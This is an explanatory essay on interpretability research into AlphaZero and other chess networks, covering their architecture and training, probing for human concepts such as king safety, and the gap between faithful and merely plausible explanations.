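# Can the neural networks of strong game-playing agents be explained in human concepts?

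## What is being asked, and why ask it of networks that play games?

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported that it started with random moves and the rules of each game, and reached a superhuman level in all three within 24 hours of training. AlphaZero judges positions with an artificial neural network, a long calculation containing millions of numbers that are adjusted during training rather than written by a programmer. Interpretability is research into what such networks compute. For game-playing networks, much of this research is about whether the quantities inside the network correspond to concepts that players have names for, such as king safety or a pinned piece.

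### One move, explained twice

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) discusses a chess position in which White's queen and rooks put pressure on a weakened black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook, but AlphaZero plays its queen to c1, away from the king. The paper explains the move much as a player would, saying that White cannot break through with the pieces where they are and should regroup them on the other wing. It adds that this plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but that no other plan keeps the advantage. A 2023 preprint of the same work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, includes the follow-up ideas (queen to c4, a rook to e1, a bishop to a4) and reports that a grandmaster with limited time for the position chose the capture.

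The other explanation consists of numbers. For any position, the network computes twenty lists of 16,384 numbers, each list from the one before it, and uses the last list to produce a probability for each legal move and a forecast of the result. The lists include everything important in the network's calculation, but they mean nothing to a chess player. The account in words may correspond to something in these lists, such as a quantity that rises when a position calls for regrouping. Or it may be a sensible commentary on the move that describes nothing the network did.

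### From the board to the lists

A neural network is made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them by multiplication and addition, and outputs a new list. Each number in the new list is the activation of one unit in the layer. A layer's activations for a game position, taken together, are its representation of that position, so the network has as many representations of a position as it has layers.

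*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the chess network's input as a stack of 119 planes, each an 8 × 8 grid like the board. Twelve planes show where the pieces stand, one for each kind of piece on each side, with a 1 on every square occupied by such a piece and a 0 elsewhere. Two more record whether the position has occurred before. The network receives these fourteen planes for the current position and the seven before it, which makes 112. The last seven planes hold castling rights, the side to move and two move counters. The input represents all of this from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is.

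Then come the twenty layers. Each outputs 256 numbers for every square of the board, and 8 × 8 × 256 gives the 16,384. Nearly all of these layers are "residual blocks", which means that a layer copies the numbers it receives and adds a correction:

new activations = max(0, old activations + g(old activations))

Here g is two convolutions. Each one computes the new numbers for a square from the old numbers on that square and its immediate neighbours, so information spreads across the board one square per convolution. A bishop on a1 can affect the numbers for h8 only after seven convolutions. The max sets negative results to zero, and the network caps results at 15. Because each block adds to what it received, a given unit tends to respond to similar positions from one layer to the next.

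Programmers chose the meaning of every number in the input, but no one chose what the numbers in the twenty layers mean. After those layers, the network splits into two "heads", whose outputs again have defined meanings. The policy head gives a probability for each move, from a table of 73 kinds of movement for each of the 64 squares. The value head gives the expected result of the game as a single number from −1 (loss) to +1 (win).

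The same layer can have different numbers in different studies. Schut and colleagues count 19 residual blocks and call the last one layer 19, while McGrath and colleagues call the end of the same stack layer 20, apparently because they count an initial convolution as layer 1.

### Self-play, and the search on top of the network

AlphaZero's network starts with random parameters (the adjustable numbers), so its outputs are useless at first. It improves through self-play, in which the program plays both sides of each game and trains the network on those games.

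At every turn, a separate procedure called Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position, favouring moves that the policy gives a high probability, that have led to positions with a high value, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. In training, Silver and colleagues ran 800 simulations per move. The search then converts the number of times it tried each move from the current position into new move probabilities, and the program uses these to pick its move.

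When the game ends, each position in it comes with two targets. One is π, the probabilities that the search arrived at, and the other is z, the result (+1, 0 or −1). Training adjusts the parameters to make this sum small, with v for the network's value and p for its policy:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty on large parameters

The squared term shrinks as the forecast approaches the actual result, and the logarithmic term shrinks as the policy approaches the search's probabilities. Searching usually improves on the policy it began with, so the network learns from a slightly better player than itself, and each improvement in the network makes the next search better. For chess, this loop ran through 44 million games in nine hours on several thousand specialised processors, without using any human moves.

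Nearly all the evidence concerns the network without search, which is a much weaker player than the two combined. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in a tournament between programs and on 10,000 chess puzzles. They included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's principles. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means the stronger side should score about ten points for each one its opponent scores.

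| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value alone | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value alone | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |

These ratings compare the programs with each other and are little help in predicting how any of them would do against people. By the Elo formula, AlphaZero's policy alone should score about two points in a hundred games against the same network with search. AlphaZero's famous match results came from the network and search together. When it beat the engine Stockfish in 2017, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, it had a minute to search for each move.

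Newer networks have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a recent Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search. In one position from the paper, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gives that move a probability of 28.8% and gives a pawn capture a higher one, 35.8%.

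McGrath and colleagues deliberately left out the search to capture the "intuitive" side of chess. That is reasonable, and the policy does learn some of what the search finds during training. But most findings about human concepts "in AlphaZero" are therefore about the quick first judgment of a strong but beatable player. The queen move to c1 came from the whole system, which looked at many future positions, each with its own twenty lists.

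### Why games are a good place to look

Researchers had found signs of human concepts in other neural networks before anyone looked inside AlphaZero. Some image classifiers contain units that respond to mountain tops or snow, and some language models encode grammar. McGrath and colleagues point out that these networks may simply have copied human concepts, because they learned from data that people had made, and the classifiers also learned to sort pictures into categories that people had chosen. A network that learns by self-play has no human data to copy concepts from.

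According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of the game, input and output planes shaped like the board, the typical number of legal moves (to scale the random noise that keeps games varied) and a limit on the length of games. Because each kind of piece has its own plane, the network is given the concept "bishop", but not "bishop pair", "passed pawn" or the idea that a queen is worth more than a knight.

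McGrath's team also argues from the program's strength. None of the earlier examples came from networks that outperform people, and a simpler network might be easier to interpret. If people rely on human concepts only because their minds are limited, one would expect those concepts to be absent from a program that plays far better than any human. McGrath's team concludes that if the concepts turn up in such a program, they will probably turn up elsewhere. The argument is fair as far as human data goes, but the table above shows that the network they examined is not superhuman by itself, which weakens the part about strength.

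Games also let researchers check a network's choices against the best ones, which most subjects do not. In chess, precalculated tables give the best move in every position with six pieces or fewer and in some with seven. For other positions, a long search by a strong engine is a good approximation. Mathematicians and programmers have solved some smaller games completely. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) uses two games with known answers, Connect Four and Chomp (players take turns biting pieces off a chocolate bar with one poisoned square), and finds that an AlphaZero-style program can become strong in both without regularly matching perfect play. So when a network departs from human thinking, researchers can sometimes tell whether it has found something better or made a mistake.

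Chess players have named many concepts over the centuries, and engine programmers have turned many of them into code. The 2016 version of Stockfish scored a position by adding up weighted, handcrafted features, including the value of the pieces, pawn structure, king safety, outposts, trapped pieces and the bishop pair. A researcher can run the engine's own function to score king safety in a hundred thousand positions. The function computes a programmer's simplified version of king safety, though, and a player may mean more by the term.

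### Different training, different networks

Later studies have looked inside many chess networks besides AlphaZero's, and these networks learned in quite different ways. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) distinguishes self-play programs such as AlphaZero and Leela from networks that imitate an engine's judgments and from networks that learn only from the moves in game records.

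The best-known imitator is the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess, had Stockfish 16 estimate the winning chances after every legal move in every position, and trained the network to predict those 15.3 billion estimates. Without searching, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs there. Human ideas can enter the network through the positions, which come from human games, and through Stockfish 16, whose evaluation network learned from an older Stockfish with human rules of thumb built in. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), which examines the same network for human concepts, notes that the network's strength falls towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the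 back row. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) contrasts the aim of Ruoss and colleagues, to distil a search algorithm into a network, with its own aim of playing strength.

Training on game records rewards a network for playing well only where the people in the records did. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, describes Chess-GPT as trained only on move sequences, without a board. Maia-3 predicts human moves, including blunders, and shares its basic design with a recent version of Leela. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that this design added over 100 Elo points to Leela, enough for some versions to beat Stockfish in top computer tournaments, and also made Maia-3 the best predictor of human moves. We therefore can't tell from a network's design what kind of evidence it can provide. Finding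 human concepts in Maia-3 is hardly surprising, because its whole task is to predict people, but the same finding in AlphaZero would need another explanation.

### What counts as a concept

The journal version of McGrath's study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), defines a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. The bishop pair is about the simplest case:

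c(position) = 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise

Mobility is harder to define as a function. Everyone agrees that it has to do with how freely the pieces can move, but whoever writes the function must decide how much each available square is worth and whether to count squares guarded by an enemy pawn. Two engines may therefore use different functions that are both called mobility.

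The definition makes the question testable, because researchers can check whether a simple model, called a probe, can predict c from a layer's activations. Any function of the position counts as a concept, including ones no player would care about, so whether the concepts are human depends on which functions the researcher chooses. This method can only find concepts that someone has already written down.

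Schut and colleagues wanted to find ideas that people do not yet have, so they needed a different definition of a concept. They define it as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task, contains nothing superfluous, and can be passed on. For example, someone who has grasped what a beak is can use it to identify birds. They represent a concept in AlphaZero as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and they test it by checking whether another network plays certain positions better after studying examples of it. A concept defined this way can stretch over a sequence of moves and does not need a name. This suits the idea behind the queen move to c1, which they describe as roughly a matter of manoeuvres that span the whole board, while warning that any such label oversimplifies.

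## Why would representations unlike human concepts limit interpretability?

The account in words of AlphaZero's queen move to c1 may match nothing in the network's numbers, and McGrath and colleagues begin their study with this kind of worry. If a strong network's representations bear no resemblance to human concepts, they write, people will have only a limited ability to understand faithful explanations of its decisions, and may have to settle for "some alternative rationalisation". They give the argument in a sentence or two. Written out step by step, it needs three premises:

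1. A faithful explanation of a network's decision reports the factors that the network computed with.
2. People can follow an explanation only in terms that they already have or can acquire.
3. The factors that the network computed with match nothing that people have or can acquire.

If all three premises are true, every explanation of the decision is either unfaithful or impossible for anyone to follow. The premises about faithfulness and about what people can follow concern explanation in general, so we can assess them without examining a network's internals. The premise about the network's factors has to be tested by experiment, and it may be true of some networks but not others.

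### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers often conflate. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's decision, and plausible if it convinces people. Their example of an explanation that is only plausible comes from a separate program, trained on human-written explanations to produce text for each of the model's decisions. Training makes the text sound more human, but nothing ties it to the model's calculation. Someone could train such a program on chess forums and have it explain the move to c1 without access to AlphaZero's network.

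Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's approval cannot show whether an explanation is faithful to a model's reasoning, because anyone who could compare the two would not need the explanation. They also reject the seemingly more objective test of whether people do better at a task with the explanation than without it. They imagine a system that is meant to highlight the words a model relied on, but instead highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with what the model computed. Similarly, a chess player might improve after hearing that White should regroup on the other wing, which would show that the advice is good but not that the network computed anything like it.

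People have misread real interpretability tools in a similar way. Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on both AlphaZero studies, spent years on methods that mark the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's answer. In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) recalls that in 2018 she and her colleagues replaced a trained classifier's parameters with random ones. The classifier's answers became meaningless, but the marked images looked almost the same as before. People had been seeing reasons for the classifier's answers in images that hardly depended on what it had learned.

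An explanation that correctly predicts a network's moves may not describe how the network chooses them. Two programs could choose the same move in every chess position, one by calculating and the other by looking the move up in an enormous table. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the idea that accurate prediction is enough to an assumption behind much of the research, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which is hard to believe in general. Wrong predictions still count against an explanation, because they show that it has left out or misdescribed something.

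Another objection is that people explain moves to each other without mentioning what happens in anyone's head. For example, "White cannot break through with the pieces where they are" is a true and easily understood explanation of why the queen belongs on c1. But it explains why the move is good, and would be just as true if a random-number generator had picked the move. This objection does not affect the premise about faithfulness as long as we apply that premise only to explanations of why this network chose the move.

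The argument's conclusion is less certain because it treats faithfulness as all or nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. An explanation might be faithful enough for some models, tasks or regions of the inputs but not others. In chess, it could be accurate for endgames with few pieces but misleading for crowded middlegames. People would then face a trade-off between detail and error, which is more hopeful than having to choose between an unfaithful explanation and an incomprehensible one.

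### Terms that people could acquire

The premise about what people can follow would be false without its last words, "or can acquire", because people can learn new concepts. Every chess player had to learn what a "pin" was before they could follow an explanation that used the word. Kim's example is the Korean word *jeong*, which means an attachment somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and only grows with time. English has no equivalent, but an English speaker can clearly come to understand the word properly by learning a good deal about Korean culture.

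In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that humans and machines have differing concepts. They propose coining new words, some for machine concepts that people need to learn and others for human concepts that people want to teach machines. They accept that existing terms are not enough, but their proposal only makes sense if people can learn new terms for at least some of the machine's concepts. It is therefore less pessimistic than the title, which sounds like the pessimistic conclusion of McGrath's argument.

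A new word is useful only if people can learn to apply it. Naming the quantity that unit 5,000 in layer 12 computes doesn't by itself help anyone understand it. People would also need examples they could generalize from, or a definition short enough to keep in mind.

### Long and short descriptions

Taken literally, the premise about the network's factors is always false in chess, because people can define any function of the position in familiar terms. They could define any quantity in the network by listing every possible position in ordinary chess language and giving the quantity's value for each, though the list would be too long for anyone to write or read.

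What matters is therefore whether a short description exists. One way to make this more exact is to fix a vocabulary (chess terms and arithmetic, for instance) and a limit of k words, and to define, for some quantity f that the network computes:

e(k) = the smallest share of positions on which a definition of at most k words gets f wrong

"Wrong" here means off by more than an agreed margin. As the permitted length k grows, the error rate e(k) can only fall or stay the same, and it reaches zero for a long enough definition. If f is whether the player to move has the bishop pair, twenty words are enough. For another quantity, a definition as long as a book might still be wrong half the time. Jacovi and Goldberg's degrees of faithfulness apply here too, since a reader can choose the length of a description and accept the error that comes with it. Learning a term makes descriptions shorter.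 Once a player knows what "passed pawn" means, every definition that uses the idea can omit several lines about files and enemy pawns.

Nobody can calculate e(k), because that would require trying every possible definition. Finding a short, accurate definition proves that one exists, but failing to find one proves little, since the right idea may not have occurred to anybody. *Chasing my dreams to communicate with machines* (Kim, 2023), a set of lecture slides, lists three possible reasons why people's picture of what a machine knows might be wrong. Researchers may have built their tools on wrong assumptions, the tools may not do what people expect, or the machine's knowledge may be beyond human understanding. Researchers would see the same failure to explain the machine in all three cases.

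McGrath and colleagues are a little too pessimistic in suggesting that further investigation would be unlikely to be useful if AlphaZero's representations had no correspondence with human concepts. Their conclusion would follow if people could never extend their concepts. But an investigation could be very useful if the network's factors had short descriptions that nobody had thought of yet.

### Three ways to differ from human thinking

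The mildest difference is when a network uses a familiar concept but weighs it differently than people do. Schut and colleagues give an example from the opening, in which a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3. AlphaZero instead played it to g5, to provoke a black pawn to h6 before retreating to e3. In one continuation from AlphaZero's search, White later gives up the queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six, and goes on developing pieces. The sacrifice works because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king vulnerable. Without that pawn, White would be lost.

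The arithmetic of such a decision can be very simple. Suppose that a player judges the position after the sacrifice by adding two terms:

score = a × material + b × weakness of the enemy king

Suppose a player scores a sacrifice as a × material + b × the weakness of Black's king, where material is −3 and the king's weakness is 2 (the 2 and the weights are invented). A player with a = 1 and b = 1 gets −1 and rejects the sacrifice, while a player with a = 0.6 and b = 1.2 gets +0.6 and plays it. Both use the same two concepts, and "it cares less about material and more about the king" is a short enough explanation for a beginner. Schut's team says that AlphaZero places less importance on material and more on space and active pieces, but they infer this from its moves in examples like this one and have not measured a smaller weight for material in the network.

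A network that weighs a concept differently than humans do can appear to lack it. Stockfish's score for threats, for example, depends both on which threats exist and on how much the engine's programmers thought each should count. McGrath and colleagues note that a poor match between that score and AlphaZero's activations could mean that the network does not compute the threats or that it values them differently.

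People may also lack a concept that they could learn, which this reference calls a machine-only concept. An invented example is the number of a side's rooks and queens that can each reach either the a-, b- or c-file or the f-, g- or h-file in one move, with at least one square available in each group. A rook on d3 with the rest of the third rank empty counts, but a rook on h1 blocked by its own king on g1 and pawn on h2 does not. Chess players talk about switching a rook from one wing to the other, but they have no standard name for this number. If a network used it to judge attacks, a player could learn it in a minute once someone had discovered it.

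Real candidates are harder to define. In another position from Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move to d2, preparing to push a pawn to b4 in front of White's own king. The rooks later cross the board to attack on the same file. A grandmaster who studied the line called the pawn push "not natural". Schut's team could describe the idea only loosely, as a mixture of improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses. Without a definition, the team tried to teach such ideas to four grandmasters through examples.

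A computation with no short description would support McGrath's argument, but an example of one also has to be invented. The network's twelve piece planes have 64 squares each, which makes 768 possible facts such as "white knight on c3". Suppose a unit in the network has a separate weight for every pair of these facts, and its activation is the sum of the weights for all the pairs present on the board. Each of the nearly 300,000 weights can be put in plain language ("add 0.31 if there is a white knight on c3 and a black bishop on g7"), but reading them all out at one per second would take about 80 hours. If the weights follow no pattern, a person who had read them all could calculate the activation but not say what it measures.

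If someone then noticed that all the large weights belonged to pairs in which one piece attacks the other, "it adds up attacks" would be a short and roughly accurate description after all. Classifying a quantity as unlike human concepts is therefore always provisional. A familiar concept can also be hard to explain because of how it is weighted. According to Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero has its own way of determining which concepts are relevant in which position. In the bishop example, a single pawn move decides whether giving up the queen wins or loses. If a and b in the formula above changed from position to position by a rule that nobody could state briefly, an explanation could use the words "material" and "king safety" correctly and still leave out most of what determined the move.

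### Kim's two overlapping spaces

In a 2022 invited talk at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Kim described what humans can represent and what machines can represent as two partly overlapping spaces, according to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022). The purpose of a language between humans and AI would be to enlarge the overlap. She did not expect this language to look like any human one, and thought people would probably need many, since a language suited to construction would be of little use for writing.

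Schut and colleagues label the human space H and the machine space M, which gives three regions: M ∩ H for what both have, H − M for what only humans have, and M − H for what only machines have. They use the labels loosely, for both knowledge and representations. Even in chess, H − M is not empty. People sometimes choose a complicated position because a human opponent is likely to make a mistake in it, and Schut's team points out that AlphaZero disregards such considerations because it learned only from games against itself.

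Kim's example for M − H is move 37 in a game that AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators found the move very strange, and it turned the course of the game. Its strangeness is only weak evidence that AlphaGo used a concept that people lack. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman play: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. Any of these could produce an unexpected move. Kim said in 2023 that people could perhaps understand move 37 in retrospect with "pages of details", but did not know how to generalise it. In the terms used above, they may have a long description of why this move worked but no short one that would tell them when to play another like it.

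The picture also leaves out some differences that matter for explanation. A familiar concept with an unusual weight belongs in the overlap, because both sides have it, even though it can produce moves that baffle a grandmaster. M − H contains machine-only concepts, which people could learn, and computations that have no short description. When people learn a machine-only concept, H grows and the concept moves into the overlap. People can't learn a computation with no short description in the same way unless somebody finds a pattern in it.

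Kim blames the failure of the pixel-marking methods on researchers who acted as if M and H were the same. Her own evidence points at least as much to faulty tools. She and her colleagues proved that, for a common family of these methods, the following holds when someone uses them to decide whether a feature affects the output near a given input:

P(true positive) ≤ 1 − P(true negative)

The right-hand side is the false alarm rate, so the methods detect real effects no more often than they report nonexistent ones, which is no better than guessing. The remedy she mentions is to change the input slightly many times and observe the output, which takes more computing but no new concepts. These failures therefore do not show that the classifiers used concepts people cannot understand.

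### Could an explanation do without concepts?

Some researchers hope to avoid this problem by describing a network's circuits, meaning which units feed into which others and what operations the connections carry out. Such an arithmetical description can be accurate to any level of detail, whether or not the units correspond to human concepts. *Do neural networks learn human concepts?*, a short AI Impacts web page that calls the matter an open question, quotes an encouraging 2020 report by Chris Olah and colleagues, who were surprised by how understandable an image classifier was at the level of circuits. They could see how it assembled a circle detector from curves, or a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and they found circuits that carried out logical operations such as AND and OR.

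But the description of the dog's head is readable because its parts are eyes and a snout. Without those words, it would be only a statement that one numbered unit is high when four others are. Olah's team could use human concepts because the units happened to match them, and McGrath's argument is based on the possibility that they might not.

The number of steps in the computation also makes it hard to follow. Each convolution in AlphaZero's residual blocks has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 weights, or 589,824. The nineteen blocks contain 38 convolutions, with about 22 million weights in total. The network applies these weights at each of the 64 squares, so evaluating one position takes well over a billion multiplications. Excluding the search, a person checking one multiplication per second would need about forty years.

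To understand why the network chose a move, a person has to summarise these steps by describing what large groups of them accomplish. If a group computes whether the enemy king is exposed, a few words are enough. If it computes something with no short description, the summary will be long or inaccurate, whatever evidence it is based on. Circuits can still help a great deal in checking whether an explanation is faithful to the network. If someone proposes that a group of units computes king safety, a researcher can test this by tracing the connections, without relying on how convincing the proposal sounds.

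### What depends on the answer

People may want to check an AI system for dangerous reasoning before they trust it with anything important. An inspector who looks inside it only for known warning signs will miss reasoning that takes place in other terms. Kim argues that unexpected machine behaviour is likely to come from M − H, and that people would be better prepared for it if they expanded what they know. She gives no measurements, and AlphaZero's queen sacrifice suggests that familiar concepts with unusual weights can surprise people too. An inspector would therefore need to know both which concepts the system uses and how much weight it gives each one. Where the reasoning has no short description, the inspector could not read it and would have to rely on testing what the system does.

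Courts and other institutions need to distinguish a model's real reasons from rationalisations. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether an offender will commit another crime, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation cited earlier convictions but the prediction actually depended on the offender's address, the judge would see no reason to object. Jacovi and Goldberg say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in such a case, which would make it worse than no explanation.

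The third use is learning from systems that do something better than people. Schut and colleagues mention medicine, where a program that diagnoses cancer more accurately than doctors would be useful by itself, but doctors who understood the grounds for its diagnoses could apply them to new problems. Faithfulness matters less here than it does to the inspector or the judge. A lesson that improves doctors' diagnoses is useful even if it misdescribes the program's calculation. Similarly, the advice to regroup White's pieces may be sound chess regardless of what the twenty lists of numbers contain.

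## How can one tell whether a network represents a human concept?

To look for a concept such as king safety or mobility in AlphaZero, researchers usually train a probe, a simple model that predicts the concept from the activations of one layer. If the probe does well on new positions, the layer contains information about the concept in a form that a simple model can use.

### Fitting a probe

The researcher first needs a concept function and a large set of positions. McGrath and colleagues took some of their functions from Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation and wrote another 116 themselves, for features such as forks, pins and contested files. They drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games, removed duplicate positions, and recorded each concept's value and the network's activations for each remaining position. For continuous concepts, they trained each probe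 on 100,000 positions and reserved two separate sets of 30,000, one for tuning the probe and one for the final score.

The probe itself is a weighted sum. If z₁ to z₁₆₃₈₄ are the activations of one layer, its prediction is

g = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

Fitting the probe means finding the weights w and the constant b that make this loss as small as possible over the N training positions:

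loss = (1/N) Σ (g − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₆₃₈₄| + |b|)

The first term is the average squared difference between the prediction and the concept's true value c. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds λ times the absolute value of each weight. If λ is 0.01, a weight of 0.1 adds 0.001, so it lowers the total only if it reduces the average squared error by more than that. Most weights end up at exactly zero, and the probe uses a small fraction of the units.

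Probes need some constraint because a model with thousands of weights can fit almost any small set of examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes on an image classifier's activations without a penalty on the probes' weights, using 100 training images for each of 148 concepts. Every probe classified its own training images perfectly, but average accuracy on new images was 81%.

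For a yes/no concept such as the bishop pair, the probe applies the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) to the weighted sum, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A result above 0.5 counts as a yes.

### Scoring it on new positions

For continuous concepts, McGrath's team measured success with the coefficient of determination, where c̄ is the concept's average value over the test positions:

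r² = 1 − Σ (c − g)² / Σ (c − c̄)²

Suppose a layer has only three units, the concept is a mobility score, and the fitted probe is g = 2z₁ − z₃ + 1, with a weight of zero for z₂. The table shows this probe applied to five new positions, with invented numbers.

| Position | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Prediction g | True value c | (c − g)² | (c − c̄)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
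| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 16 |

The squared errors add up to 4, and the squared distances from the average (c̄ = 5) add up to 40, so r² = 1 − 4/40 = 0.9. Perfect predictions would score 1. A probe that always predicted 5, whatever the activations, would score 0, and a probe that did worse than that would have a negative score.

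Yes/no concepts need a different score:

s = 2 × (share of positions the probe gets right) − 1

Random guessing scores 0 on average, and perfect accuracy scores 1. The score is only meaningful if the test set has equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, which McGrath's team ensured. If 95% of positions contained no fork, a probe that always answered "no" would score 0.9 without detecting any forks. Many other studies report plain accuracy, where 90% is equivalent to a score of 0.8 here.

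### The information was already in the input

A concept is a function of the position, and the position is what the network receives, so the input already determines the concept's value exactly. Later layers can't improve on that. *Information theory* has a theorem about this called the data processing inequality, which *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) summarises as "data processing does not help". For an input x and a layer's activations z, it states that

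I(c; z) ≤ I(c; x)

where I(c; z) is the amount of information that z carries about c. The network can lose information about king safety, but it can never create any.

A network can make the information in its input easier to use. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an image encrypted with a reversible code, which contains the same information as the original but is much harder for people to understand. A probe's score therefore measures how easily one very limited kind of model can extract the concept from a layer.

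To find out whether the network contributed anything, the researcher can fit the same kind of probe to the raw input. If every square on the plane for the player's own bishops gets a weight of 1, the sum is 2 when the player has both bishops and less when they don't (ignoring the rare games in which a pawn becomes a bishop). A probe could therefore detect the bishop pair perfectly without any network. A weighted sum of the piece planes generally can't detect check, because whether a piece attacks the king can depend on the squares between them. For example, a rook on e1 attacks a king on e8 only if the six squares between them are empty. If a probe detects check much better from layer 5 than from the input, the first five layers have probably done some of the computation needed to detect it.

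### Probes that do the work themselves

A more powerful probe might have done that work by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this danger in ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers. They trained probes to predict whether a word was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other grammatical types. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random type, which it kept wherever it appeared. Nothing in ELMo's training reflected these random types, so a probe could only predict them by memorising which type each word had.

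A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the meaningless control task. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units did about as well on the real task, with 97.3%, but it also reached 92.8% on the control. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies "selectivity". It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network. When they shrank the hidden layer to ten units, selectivity rose to 16.6 points with hardly any loss of accuracy on the real task.

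McGrath's team also used a random control, but a weaker one. They replaced the concept with a random number for each position. The numbers for the training positions are unrelated to those for the test positions, so even an extremely powerful probe should score about zero on the test. The control could reveal that test positions had leaked into the training set, but it doesn't measure how much the probe could learn by itself. To limit that learning, they relied mainly on a simple probe that is sparse and linear.

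A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control might assign a random number to each of the roughly 3,600 legal placements of the two kings. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) warns that it is unclear how to extend these control tasks from words to sentences. A chess position is more like a sentence, since the same one seldom recurs. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the tasks are too artificial, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same label in the control.

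According to Belinkov, some researchers prefer the most powerful probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information a layer contains. That is the right choice for finding out whether a layer has lost information. But the chess input already contains every concept, so a sufficiently powerful probe would succeed on the input too, and we would learn very little about AlphaZero from its success.

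### Untrained networks

Random parameters can make a concept easier to read. A unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so it detects a combination that a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ can't isolate. In a layer with thousands of random units, some will respond to roughly useful combinations by chance, and the probe can use those units. An AlphaZero layer also gives the probe more than twice as many numbers as the input does (16,384 against 7,616).

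Linear probes can be highly accurate even on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's probe reached 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word lists. The control task showed a larger difference. Selectivity was 31.4 points for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, where the probe relied more on recognising individual words. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) follows a 24-layer network through training. Before training, linear probes had a median accuracy of 65.3% or 80.2%, depending on which activations they used, when guessing would give 50%. At the first saved stage of training, the median was already 99.8%. Nearly every concept was then so close to 100% that accuracy could no longer show which ones the network encoded better, or whether further training changed anything.

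McGrath's team fitted the same kind of probe at many stages of AlphaZero's training, starting with random parameters. This is a good control because a rise in the probe's score over training must come from a change in the network.

### Correlated properties

Even with these controls, a probe may have found a different property that usually accompanies the concept. For example, a king is usually in less danger after the players have exchanged queens, so a probe for king safety could score fairly well on a layer that encoded only whether the queens were still on the board. Testing the probe on new positions from the same collection of games wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the absence of queens is correlated with king safety in those positions too.

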